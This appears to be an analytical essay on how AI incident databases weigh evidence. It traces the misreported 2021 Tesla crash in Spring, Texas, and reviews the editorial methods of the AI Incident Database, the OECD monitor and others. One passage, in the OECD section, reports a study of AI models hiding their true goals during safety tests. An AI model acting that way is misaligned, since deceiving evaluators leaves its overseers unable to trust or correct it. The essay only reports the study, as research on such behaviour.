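The value of a second source is easiest to see in odds. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. Now suppose that a news report of this kind is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Reading one multiplies the odds by 4:

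- One report: 4 to 9, or 4/13, which is 31%.
- Two independent reports: 16 to 9, or 16/25, which is 64%.
- Two reports, one of which copies the other: still 4 to 9, or 31%.

The copy adds no evidence because, given the first report, it would exist whether or not the claim is true. A reader who counts the copy as a second source will think the claim is probably true when it is probably false. The error grows quickly with more copies. Nine reports that all repeat one original leave the probability at 31%, but multiplying the odds by 4 for each report gives more than 99.99%.

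Real cases fall between these extremes. If the second reporter copied most of the story but phoned one extra witness, the second report might multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, which gives odds of 6 to 9, or 40%. The result also depends on how likely the claim was at the start. Two independent reports raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 94%, so the two-source rule is a strict test for ordinary claims but a weak one for surprising claims.

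Syndication makes copies very common. Few newspapers can send a reporter to every event, so they buy stories from agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press and print them under their own headlines. After a fatal Tesla crash in Spring, a suburb of Houston, on 17 April 2021, Reuters interviewed Mark Herman, the constable whose officers had responded to it. Claims Journal (2021), an insurance trade publication, ran the story. So did a Malaysian newspaper, under the headline *US probes fatal Tesla crash believed to be driverless* (Reuters, 2021), and a Bangladeshi one, The Business Standard, under *Texas police to demand Tesla crash data as Musk denies Autopilot use*. The evidence "clearly suggested" that nobody was in the driver's seat in the Claims Journal version, and "clearly indicated" it in the other two. Someone searching for corroboration would find three publishers in three countries,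 with different headlines and slightly different wording, all relying on one interview.

The chain can also be longer. Fortune printed the Associated Press story *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021), which took its main quotation from Herman's interview with KHOU, a Houston television station. Nobody in that chain behaved badly. The agency credited the station, as its rules require, and that credit lets a tracker follow the claim back.

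News reports sometimes don't credit their sources, but a shared mistake can suggest that two reports relied on the same one. The New York Times' *2 Killed in Driverless Tesla Car Crash, Officials Say* (2021) put the Spring crash at 11:25 p.m. and attributed the account to Herman. KPRC 2, a local station, gave the same time in *‘No one was driving the car’* (2021) without naming a source. The crash happened at about 9:07 p.m., and two newsrooms are unlikely to have made the same error independently.

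Some of these newsrooms did their own interviews, but that did not make their reports independent evidence that the claim was true. If five reporters each call the same constable, they establish that he made the claim, but all five rely on his evidence for whether it is true.

### The Tesla crash at Spring, Texas

Rescuers found two men in the burnt-out Model S, one in the front passenger seat and the owner in the back. Herman told several news organisations that nobody had been driving. Fortune reported that his officers felt "very confident just with the positioning of the bodies". He told the Wall Street Journal that they were "almost 99.9 percent sure", though Wired noted, in an article listed in the AI Incident Database, that their inquiry was not complete. KHOU reported that investigators were "100 percent certain".

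Herman also cited witnesses, telling Reuters that people had said the men left to test-drive the car without a driver. The New York Times reported that the men's wives watched them leave and heard them talk about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to supervise. KPRC quoted a brother-in-law who thought the owner "may have" climbed into the back seat after reversing out of the driveway. None of these accounts describes anyone seeing the car move with an empty driver's seat.

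The Associated Press reported Herman's certainty about the seat but added that it was unclear whether driver assistance was on. KPRC published a photograph with a caption calling the car "a self-driving Tesla vehicle", as if that were settled. The constable was wrong about the seat, though an officer using the Admiralty Code might fairly have given him a good letter for reliability, since he was a senior official with access to the scene and no obvious reason to mislead.

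Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied in a tweet on 19 April that the data logs recovered so far showed Autopilot was not enabled. He added that the street lacked the lane lines Autopilot needs. The Verge's *Tesla claims someone was in the driver’s seat in deadly Texas crash* (2021) reported that a week later Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said on an earnings call that the steering wheel was deformed, which suggested that somebody had been sitting behind it. Tesla had a great deal to gain from this account. A general denial from a company in that position is weak evidence, because the company would probably issue one whether or not it was true. But Musk's claims were specific enough for federal investigators to test.

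The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that establishes the causes of transport accidents, investigated the crash. Its preliminary report of May 2021 (NTSB, 2021) described footage from the owner's home security camera, which showed him getting into the driver's seat, his passenger getting into the front passenger seat, and the car accelerating out of view. From there it travelled only about 550 feet before leaving the road. Investigators tested a similar Tesla on the street and found that cruise control was available there but Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was not.

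In October the NTSB (2021) reported that both front seats were occupied when the car crashed, that an impact had damaged the steering wheel, and that the car had reached 67 mph. Its final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, published in February 2023, gives the probable cause as the driver's excessive speed and failure to control the car because he was impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

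The final report also explains the empty seat. According to CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash*, which quotes the report, the available evidence suggested that the driver moved to the back after the crash. The car's event recorder showed that his seat belt was connected when the car crashed and that the accelerator had moved in a way "consistent with driver activity" in the preceding five seconds. Smoke inhalation contributed to his death, so he survived the impact at least briefly. A body in the back seat is strong evidence that the driver's seat was empty during the crash only if the driver could not have moved there afterwards.

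Investigators can be most confident in the finding on Autopilot itself. *U.S. probe finds no evidence of Tesla Autopilot use*, by Shepardson and Jin, reports that the Board reviewed the data and found that this owner had never used the system, up to the car's last transmission on the day of the crash. The data may have come through Tesla, but the test on the street did not rely on the company's account. The Board's conclusion that cruise control was off involves more inference. Cruise control could have been on, but it would have gone no faster than about 30 mph on that road, so it could not account for a speed of 67 mph even if the Board was wrong.

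In the sentence "a self-driving car killed two men", the deaths were certain from the first night, but the claim that an AI system was involved rested on one constable's inference and turned out to be false. Every outlet that quoted him accurately had followed the rules of reporting. Electrek's *Tesla releases more details about fatal crash in Texas* (2021) argued that reporters were not wrong to pass on what the police believed, as long as they also shared new information when it arrived. That is a fair standard for a newspaper, but a tracker has a harder job because its readers come years later and expect it to include whatever has been learned since.

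### How the trackers record it now

In December 2026, almost four years after the final report, the AI Incident Database still lists the crash as an AI incident. *Incident 337* is titled "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People", where ACC stands for adaptive cruise control. According to the description, the car was "reportedly" travelling at high speed on cruise control. Nine reports support the record, all from 2021 and none from the NTSB.

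The mention of cruise control probably goes back to Moravy's remarks on the earnings call. Discussing a study that Tesla had carried out with the authorities, he said that adaptive cruise control "only engaged when the driver was buckled" and above 5 mph, and that it only accelerated to 30 mph in the distance available. He may have been describing either a test of the system on that street or the fatal drive. Electrek took him to mean the fatal drive, but noted that the system apparently wasn't involved in the crash itself. The Drive's *NTSB Reports Tesla Model S Owner Killed in Fiery April Crash* went further, reporting that Tesla had confirmed the feature was on at the time of the accident. The record has therefore dropped the unsupported claim that the driver's seat was empty but added an unsupported claim about cruise control.

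The word "reportedly" keeps the description narrowly true, since some outlets did report it. The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms, so there is a case for keeping the entry. But a reader who counts deaths involving AI systems will count these two, and the page has no warning against doing so. Automated labels have made this worse. Software had filed the crash under "overreliance and unsafe use", and a second revision now adds "lack of capability or robustness", a category for AI systems that fail to perform. According to the page, no person has corrected the labels. Under Airwars's rules, this allegation would be graded "discounted" because later evidence has overturned it.

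Trackers faced a similar problem with a newer crash in the same county, while the facts were still coming in. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a road in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told investigators that an automated driving system was on. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) classes the crash as an incident because the death was "directly linked" to the car operating under Autopilot.

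The driver was partly right. According to the NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system than standard Autopilot, but then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street when it crashed. The evidence that AI was involved is therefore much stronger than in the Spring crash. There is much less evidence that the system contributed to the death, and the Board has yet to determine the probable cause. In late November, the OECD's entry still named Autopilot and did not mention the accelerator.

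The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1552* handles the same crash better, although it lists only one report. The entry records that the driver reportedly told investigators the system was engaged, and that a Tesla vice president reportedly said the driver had overridden it. It attributes each claim to its source, so an editor can add the Board's findings without retracting anything.

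## The AI Incident Database: a source hierarchy and cautious wording in place of grades

The AI Incident Database collects publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm, and its editors do not decide whether those allegations are true. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) makes this the governing principle of the current rules, dated 1 October 2026. It says the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". McGregor started the database and Atherton edits it. Editors do assess the evidence when they choose which events to admit, which source to build a record on and how firmly to word it, but they don't store the result as a grade.

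### Which events get in

An editor admits an event if the answer to five questions is yes:

1. Is there a specific event? A trend or a general risk doesn't qualify.
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? The exact model can be unknown, but a source must establish that AI played some part.
3. Did the AI help to produce the harm? The working test is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
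4. Was there harm or credible near harm? Near harm means that something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't.
5. Is there enough evidence? A single source will do if it backs up the core of the story, but the editor must be able to express any uncertainty without speculating.

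The questions narrowly limit the kind of event but require little proof. They exclude laboratory demonstrations, routine outages and chatbot errors that nobody relied on. One adequate source is enough, even for a claim that the Associated Press would normally want a second source to support. The record of the man with bromide poisoning passes the second and third questions largely on the patient's word. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), an earlier explanation of the rules, states that the decision depends mostly on whether someone alleges that the event meets the criteria.

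There is a good reason for the single-source rule. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and a two-source rule would make this worse, because a harm in a small town may only ever get one story. But readers can infer very little about the strength of the evidence from an incident's inclusion in the database.

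### Which source comes first

Every record starts from a baseline report, the source an editor uses to establish the event. Editors should prefer, in this order:

1. A primary public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing, an official investigation or a company disclosure.
2. An independent report with clear sourcing, enough detail and a stable public address.
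3. A specialised or local source with facts that are not available elsewhere.
4. A firsthand social-media post, if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it.

This order does not rank sources by reliability. The top level includes official investigations, which contain findings, but also plaintiffs' court filings, which contain accusations, and companies' disclosures about their own products, which come from an interested party. Atherton and McGregor note that a primary source can be authoritative about what an institution did and still protect the institution on responsibility, and they think the strongest records combine primary documents with independent journalism. The editor also considers access, choosing the earliest of comparable reports without a paywall so that readers can check it.

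Editors also ask whether each source establishes that AI was involved, establishes the harm, supports the date, and will stay available, and how independent its author is. They should add reports that contain new facts, not syndicated copies. These questions come close to grading each claim separately. An editor may find, for instance, that a story establishes the injury but only asserts the AI's role in it, but the incident form has no field for recording this.

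The choice of the first report matters more than it should, because some researchers read only that one. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how companies and authorities respond to AI failures, uses only the first report attached to each of 1,200 database entries. For the Tesla crash at Spring, this method would miss the final federal report, which nobody has attached to the entry.

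### Matching words to evidence

Once the record exists, editors express the strength of the evidence in its title and description. The guide's table of preferred wording runs roughly as follows:

| State of the evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| A source alleges it, or a lawsuit is pending | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| The company or institution admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | Plain statement of what it admitted; caution about disputed causes or harm |
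| A regulator or court formally finds a violation | Plain statement of the finding, naming the body where useful |
| The parties settle without an admission | The underlying wrongdoing stays "alleged" |
| People dispute whether material is authentic or AI-generated | The judgement is attributed to whoever made it |

Cautious wording has one advantage over a single grade for the whole record, because it can attach doubt to one claim. *Incident 434* is titled "Sudden Braking by Tesla Allegedly on Self-Driving Mode Caused Multi-Car Pileup in Tunnel". "Allegedly" applies only to the self-driving mode, while the braking and the pileup are presented as facts.

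However, the top row of the table can include sources as different as a newspaper's long investigation, an accusation in a lawsuit and an anonymous post. The guide does not rank "reportedly" and "allegedly", though readers may assume that "reportedly" is stronger. Three of the guide's five title templates already include one of these words, so a qualifier may reflect the template more than any particular weakness in the evidence.

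Anything more complicated goes into the editor's note, an optional field that Atherton and McGregor want editors to use sparingly. In the AI Incident Database entry on the Pravda network, a Russian propaganda operation, the note explains that the entry covers a continuing campaign dating back to February 2022. It also links to a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online. Such a note helps someone reading the page understand what kind of record it is, but a researcher who downloads the whole database gets free-text notes for some records and none for others.

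The guide also says that if new reporting undermines a core premise of a story, editors should revise the record to reflect the uncertainty. If nothing supports the AI claim any longer, they may reclassify or remove the record. Under this rule, the entry for the Spring crash should have changed after the federal investigation. But an editor has to notice the new finding first, and the guide's audit priorities (such as inconsistent names, duplicates, weak dates and overconfident titles) don't include a routine search for later official reports. Atherton and McGregor want broad cleanup of old records done in planned projects, so the entry may be awaiting one.

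Removal has its own cost. Unlike Airwars's "discounted" label, deleting a record corrects the count without leaving any explanation behind.

### Three records that count the same

*Incident 101* concerns the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues recount that many children went into foster care and the government resigned. The harm was clearly real, but people can still disagree about how much the algorithm contributed and when the incident began.

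*Incident 589* in the AI Incident Database covers scores of AI-generated news websites that "are reportedly spreading false information". It is based on one report and describes a pattern with no particular victim or date of harm. Under the current guide, a study that describes a pattern without identifying individual events counts as an "issue", a separate category for hazards that have not yet produced a qualifying event.

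The third is *Incident 337*, the crash at Spring, where federal investigators found no sign that an AI system was involved.

A yearly chart counts each of these three records as one incident. A researcher who wanted only well-supported records might filter out titles containing "allegedly" or "reportedly", but all three would remain because none of their titles contains a qualifier. Counting the attached reports works no better. The Spring record has nine, while the record of the Katy crash, which did involve an automated system, has only one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found between 1 and 58 reports per incident across 962 incidents, and much of that variation will reflect how newsworthy an event was.

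The same wording in an old title and a new one may reflect different standards, because editors have refined the rules over time. According to the AI Incident Database, its first compilers searched Google for keywords and read the promising links on the first three pages of results.

### What the editors tell researchers, and what researchers do

Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to read the attached reports, to separate allegations from admissions and official findings, and not to present counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They warn that a lack of records is no evidence that a country or industry is safe. They also advise researchers to note the date they downloaded the data, because merging two names for the same company can change its total without any new event.

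This advice is especially important because the editorial rules allow one record for a whole campaign and another for a single episode within it, and the same report may support both. Separate records make sense for someone looking up the episode, but they mean that a single article can add two to a count of harms.

Researchers often skip this advice. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contrasts lists of software vulnerabilities with incident databases, which it describes as capturing "what actually happened". Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether each record from the OECD's monitor involved actual harm and an AI system that contributed to it, but they did not screen records from the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository this way, because people had already curated them. Any count of chatbot-related self-harm that draws on these records can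 rest on the same assumption.

Mengesha and colleagues partly defend counting incidents, arguing that so many harms go unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This holds if the real cases that editors missed outnumber the doubtful ones they included. That seems very likely for common harms such as scams with cloned voices, but less likely for rare and heavily reported harms such as deaths attributed to one company's product, where two mistaken entries could make up a large share of the total. A lower bound also doesn't help compare years or industries unless the overcounting is about the same in each.

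### Entries of doubtful eligibility

Evidence suggests that the overcounting is uneven. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, helped to write the database's first definition of an incident and later coded samples of its records. Two annotators classified each incident, and colleagues reviewed their work. In an early round of 100 records, published on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, they found that harm had occurred in 41 and had nearly occurred in 15, and they marked the other 44 "unclear/unknown". In 24 cases they could not tell whether the outcome was an accident or was expected by the people responsible.

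A later round used a stricter definition, under which someone must have experienced a harm that can be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page warns that not every incident in the database meets it. The effect varies greatly by industry:

| Sector | All coded records | Records meeting CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
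| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |

Education and law enforcement have about the same number of records in the raw count, but law enforcement has more than twice as many under the stricter definition. Some of the excluded records may still be valid incidents by the editors' own standard, since "implicated" is a looser test than "directly linked", and a definition of harm doesn't measure the strength of evidence. But the choice of definition changes what a reader would conclude from the chart.

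The AIAAIC Repository covers a wider range of events than the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC describes its contents as "incidents and controversies driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation", and a controversy can relate to AI without an AI system having harmed anyone. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) picks out entries about smog from gas turbines at a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre in India. An AI company was involved in each case, but no AI system caused the harm, so both would fail the test of causation in the AI Incident Database's guide and be excluded.

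*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined six AIAAIC entries from 2024 with a global scope and judged that three might not qualify as AI incidents, depending on the definition. Two were about companies collecting material to train their models (Adobe with competitors' images and OpenAI with YouTube videos), and the third was about journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. Six entries are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the three entries in question all fit AIAAIC's stated scope. Problems arise when someone pools the repository with other databases and calls every row an incident.

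Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They report that anyone can submit to either, that submission is voluntary and that someone reviews each entry before publication. They also found that the databases share six data fields, including title, description and date. The AI Incident Database adds the harmed parties, while AIAAIC adds a dozen more fields, including country, sector, purpose of the system and "media trigger". Neither has a field for the strength of the evidence, so AIAAIC's extra fields give researchers more ways to sort entries but don't help them set aside the weak ones.

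Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits for misreporting and misclassification. One reason is that by May 2024, four named submitters had supplied half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so their views on what counts as harm are bound to shape its contents.

### Do the reasons for not adjudicating hold up?

The editors' main reason is that they often cannot find out what happened. Paeth and colleagues argue that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps, because a company's logs may be incomplete, corrupted or destroyed. This argument is convincing for most claims about causes, but it doesn't cover cases in which someone with the power to demand evidence has already investigated, as at Spring. An editor would only have to read the federal finding to record it.

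Another reason is that experts don't agree on what counts as "AI" or "harm". The AI Incident Database therefore accepts or rejects reports under rules that expand as new cases come up, and McGregor and colleagues hoped the database would give people a place to settle such questions. This disagreement justifies admitting borderline events, but it has no bearing on whether a witness was in a position to see what they described.

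Paeth and colleagues also suggest that other people can add the missing judgements. They concede that the core editing method "does not explicitly address such uncertainty", and point to the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, a set of labels for the technical causes of incidents. Its annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential", attach the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning, and later editors can upgrade or downgrade the label. This is a good model, but it covered 188 of more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote. Its labels also express confidence about why a system failed, not about whether the reported event took place. The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes a "classification confidence" for records from the database, but this likewise concerns how to categorise them.

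Workload is probably a further reason, though the editors don't emphasize it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gave a total of 6,173 human-reviewed reports in May 2026. Grading every claim in every report by hand would take a great deal of time, and busy graders might give most claims the same grade, like the army officers who gave three-quarters of their graded messages a B2.

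Still, a grade describes how good the evidence is, so an editor can call the evidence weak without deciding that the claim is false. Editors already make a rough judgement of this kind whenever they choose a row from the wording table. If they also saved that row in a separate field (alleged, admitted, officially found, settled or disputed), researchers could filter by it, and the editors would not have to adjudicate anything new. They would have to keep the field up to date, though, and updating is what they already find hard.

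Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, took a similar approach to 487 records of failures and security flaws in AI agents. They admitted a record only if they could retrieve a source and quote a passage that established the event or the flaw. They preferred the original source, such as a vendor, researcher, court or regulator, and gave the record medium confidence if the original was unavailable and they had to rely on a secondary report. They kept another 52 leads, which lacked retrievable support, out of the statistics.

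The labels let them recalculate their results without the weaker records. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent had itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. Among the 314 high-confidence records, 70 (22%) did, so the overall rate barely depends on the weaker records. By subtraction, 11 of the 22 medium-confidence records (50%) involved real harm. The gap may not hold in a larger sample, but it suggests that claims of real harm tend to have weaker sources than demonstrations by researchers, who usually publish their own work. The AI Incident Database doesn't grade its records, so anyone looking for this pattern there would have to grade them first.

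However, the registry's labels are crude. They mostly reflect how close a source was to the event, so a vendor's account of its own product can earn high confidence. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked them while able to see them, so there is no measure of inter-rater agreement. Of the 487 records, 457 (94%) have the same grade.

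## The OECD monitor and the MIT tracker: when language models sort the reports

Human editors review every report in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses language models to decide which articles describe AI incidents, drawing on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. MIT's AI Incident Tracker starts with records chosen by the AI Incident Database's editors and uses a language model to label each one by type of risk and severity of harm. Each tracker gives its model the same instructions for every story and publishes the model's reasons so readers can look for mistakes, but neither grades the evidence that an event happened as described.

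### From news story to OECD record

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024. Suppose 12 news outlets report that Country A's gun turret wounded a farmer while firing with no person in control. The story would pass through five stages:

1. **Retrieval.** Event Registry, the news service, groups articles about the same happening into one "event" and tags it with concepts such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition". The monitor collects only events with an AI-related tag.
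2. **First sorting.** GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads Event Registry's summary of the event and discards it if it seems unrelated to AI harm. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classes what is left as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (plausible future harm) or unrelated.
3. **Article check.** The models read each of the 12 articles and label it separately, and the event takes the most common label. If seven articles describe the wounded farmer and five discuss what such turrets might do next, the event is an incident. If no article qualifies, the event drops out.
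4. **Description.** Software ranks the articles by their outlets' standing in their own countries and picks the top three, each from a different outlet. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, uses these three to write the title and summary and to fill in details such as the country and type of harm.
5. **Merging.** Software finds the ten existing records whose summaries are closest to the new one, using a numerical measure of how similar two texts are. Then o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the monitor gains a new record.

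These stages determine whether the story is about AI harm, what kind of harm it is and whether the monitor already has it. No stage checks how the reporters learned that the turret was firing on its own. The OECD states that it "does not independently verify" information from third parties, and the heading of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor as an "automated media discourse monitor". That description is accurate, because the monitor indexes what the press has reported as AI harm. But the OECD also says its goal is to track "actual AI incidents and hazards" to inform policy, and a policymaker who reads only that will think the totals are better verified than they are.

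Mistakes in the first two stages are the hardest to notice because a discarded event leaves no record. An article about a benefits office's faulty "computer system" may never get an AI tag. GPT-4o mini may also discard an event because its summary leaves out an injury that one of the articles describes.

### Popularity and majority vote

The ranking of outlets in the fourth stage comes closest to grading source reliability. The OECD says that it uses reputable outlets and that the ranking balances their popularity with fair representation of different countries. This helps because the summary of a Vietnamese story can draw on newspapers in Vietnam. But a popular outlet may be far from the event. If the three leading papers all printed one agency's account of the turret, while a small local paper sent someone to the border and learned that a soldier had fired it by remote control, the model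 would write the summary without seeing the local account.

Official documents, such as an investigator's findings, can enter the OECD monitor only if a news outlet writes about them. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, and it is developing a way for people to submit incidents.

The majority vote among articles determines whether a story is classed as an incident or a hazard, not how well it is corroborated. Articles that copy one original each get a vote, although the copies add no evidence. Twelve articles repeating a false claim of autonomous fire would produce a unanimous vote for "incident".

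In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of AI models that hid their true goals during safety tests. The OECD record *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* gathers more than 25 articles about the study. One TechCrunch article appears three times under the same headline, on TechCrunch, Yahoo Finance and RocketNews. The software labelled the TechCrunch copy a hazard and the other two "complementary information", meaning they give context but don't themselves report an incident or hazard. It labelled another outlet's article an incident on the grounds that the study had already demonstrated harm, though the record's summary describes only a concern about future harm.

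The record is classified as a hazard, as are most of its articles, which seems right under the OECD's definitions. Voting is therefore useful for smoothing out the software's inconsistency between articles, but it can't correct an error in the study they all describe.

The record also shows that the written method is out of date. The method lists three labels, and "complementary information" is not one of them. It still names models that OpenAI released in 2024 and early 2025. Researchers therefore can't be sure from the OECD's description how the monitor labelled a story last week.

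### How often the labels are wrong

The models sometimes misapply the OECD's definitions. A record dated 5 December 2026 describes an 81-year-old man in Taiwan whom a romance scammer targeted with AI-generated photographs. Bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money. The OECD defines an incident as an event that results in actual harm, but the model classed this event as an incident even though its explanation includes the fact that nobody lost money.

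No published test measures the error rate of the OECD's current method, although the previous one was tested. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the monitor used to rely on a smaller model trained to judge whether a sentence described an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot. In tests, 89% of the cases it flagged were real incidents, and it found 90% of the real ones. It was much worse at identifying the type of harm, scoring 57 out of 100. The current system uses GPT-4o, a far more capable model, so it probably makes fewer mistakes per story.

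Even a small error rate matters when real cases are rare. The OECD reports that the monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps around 10. Suppose exactly 10 of the 1,000 deserve a record. If the models find nine of them and wrongly accept just 1% of the other 990, they add nine correct records and about ten wrong ones. The article check presumably removes some of the wrong ones, but finding out how many remain would require hand-checking a sample of accepted and rejected events.

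More than 40% of the old model's training examples were real incidents, but about one in a hundred events in the news stream qualifies as one, so the model's 89% figure cannot be applied to that stream.

### Corrections that arrive after four days

The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD chose this window because it covers the peak of media attention, and warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The software writes the title and summary when it first adds the record, so an article that arrives on the third day can join the list without changing either.

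Such a window would have included the constable's mistaken account of the 2021 Tesla crash at Spring and Elon Musk's tweet, but none of the federal findings. The same limit probably explains why the OECD's record of the Katy crash still named Autopilot in late November, since the federal findings came 26 days after that crash.

If the software fails to connect a late correction to the original report, the monitor adds a second record. A report that weakens a claim of AI harm then raises the count of AI harms, which is worse than if the monitor had missed the correction. The merging stage is meant to prevent this, but it compares summaries, and "driverless Tesla kills two" may not closely resemble "investigators find that a drunk driver was at the wheel".

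*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested similar matching on the AI Incident Database. The best model compared each report with all existing incidents and ranked the incidents by similarity. The correct incident was among the top three 98% of the time when the model used the report's title and full text, and 77% of the time when it used only the title. This suggests a similarity search can usually find the right candidates if it has enough text. However, every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database. The OECD's software also has to decide whether a story describes a new incident, and it works from short summaries.

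The monitor sometimes records the same event twice, even when the stories were published on the same day. On 4 December 2026 it added two records about Bitcoin's fall below $50,000 amid fears that AI might break the cryptography behind it. Both are classified as hazards in the United States and have nearly the same title. Mengesha and colleagues also found duplicates among the monitor's records when they counted cases involving chatbots and self-harm.

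### What the total contains

In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, many of which don't describe a single event. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) is a composite built on the statistic that organisations worldwide faced a record 1,968 cyberattacks a week in 2025, 70% more than in 2023. The summary attributes the rise to AI and automation but doesn't give AI's share. The software classed it as one incident. Another record, covering a year of AI-enabled fraud in Brazil with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais, counts the same as one about a student in South Korea who used AI and a hidden camera to cheat in exams.

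The monitor generally classifies warnings as hazards. In the first days of December, it added separate records for speeches or statements by the head of the British intelligence service MI6, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Bill Gates. A speech about a danger is evidence that somebody is worried, which is not the same as a hazard. If the press covers three speeches about one danger, the monitor can record three hazards.

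Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records and credited overlapping ones to the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository. They kept 6,129 incidents from the monitor up to early September 2026, less than a third of the total it displayed three months later. The gap includes hazards, which they excluded on purpose, and three months of new records, so it is not an error rate. Still, it shows that the displayed total is not a count of harmful events. Language models did this screening too, and screening does not make the news stories better evidence.

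Even the number of records that the monitor adds each day is unclear. The OECD's method gives "around 10" in one place and "on average 30" in another. The lower figure fits 2025. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a trade-press article, reported that the monitor was adding about 330 records a month that year, or 11 a day. The higher figure fits the end of 2026. The OECD's displayed total was about 19,565 when the newest record was dated 2 December, and about 95 higher when the newest was dated 5 December. That is roughly 30 a day, though three days is a short sample. Both figures were already in the method in September 2025, so growth since then can't explain the discrepancy. The higher figure is three times the lower, a gap nearly as large as the whole increase that the OECD reports for the three years to 2025.

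### The rise from 92 to 324 a month

That increase comes from the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which puts the monthly figure at 92 in 2022 and 324 in 2025, about 3.5 times as many. The paper refers to incidents "reported by the media" and discusses which risks are gaining attention, but does not claim that harm has risen at the same pace.

Most of its analysis groups the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some shares rise, some fall and some fluctuate. Using shares removes the effect of the general growth in coverage, but a theme described as "declining" may still be receiving more reports. If privacy accounted for 20 of the 92 monthly records in 2022 and 40 of the 324 in 2025, its share would have fallen from 22% to 12% while the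 number of reported privacy incidents doubled.

The monitor also compares incidents with all AI news, and the OECD says that their share has fallen even though they seem to be getting more media attention. If this holds for the whole period from 2022 to 2025, AI news must have grown more than 3.5-fold. The falling share weakens the case that the rising incident count means AI is becoming more dangerous, but it doesn't show that AI is becoming safer. The share divides incidents by news stories rather than by exposure, so a month full of product launches lowers it even if the number of accidents stays the same.

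The OECD's change of method in November 2024 also weakens the comparison between years. The old definition of an incident was broader. It included deviations from a system's expected performance and counted simple statistical credit scoring as AI, which would have inflated the older counts. But the old model also needed a sentence that linked two named things, so it would have missed stories that the new models catch. The OECD has been relabelling its older records with the new method, which is the right remedy. Until it finishes, some of the difference between 2022 and 2025 may come from the software, and it is hard to say whether the software makes that difference look larger or smaller.

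### The MIT tracker and its confidence rating

MIT's tracker avoids many of these problems because human editors choose its events and attach the reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that labels these incidents, which calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each one. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and places the incident in one of seven areas of risk, such as misuse by malicious actors. It also classifies the cause, for example as a human or an AI, and as intentional or unintentional. In the second, it scores the severity of the harm in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement.

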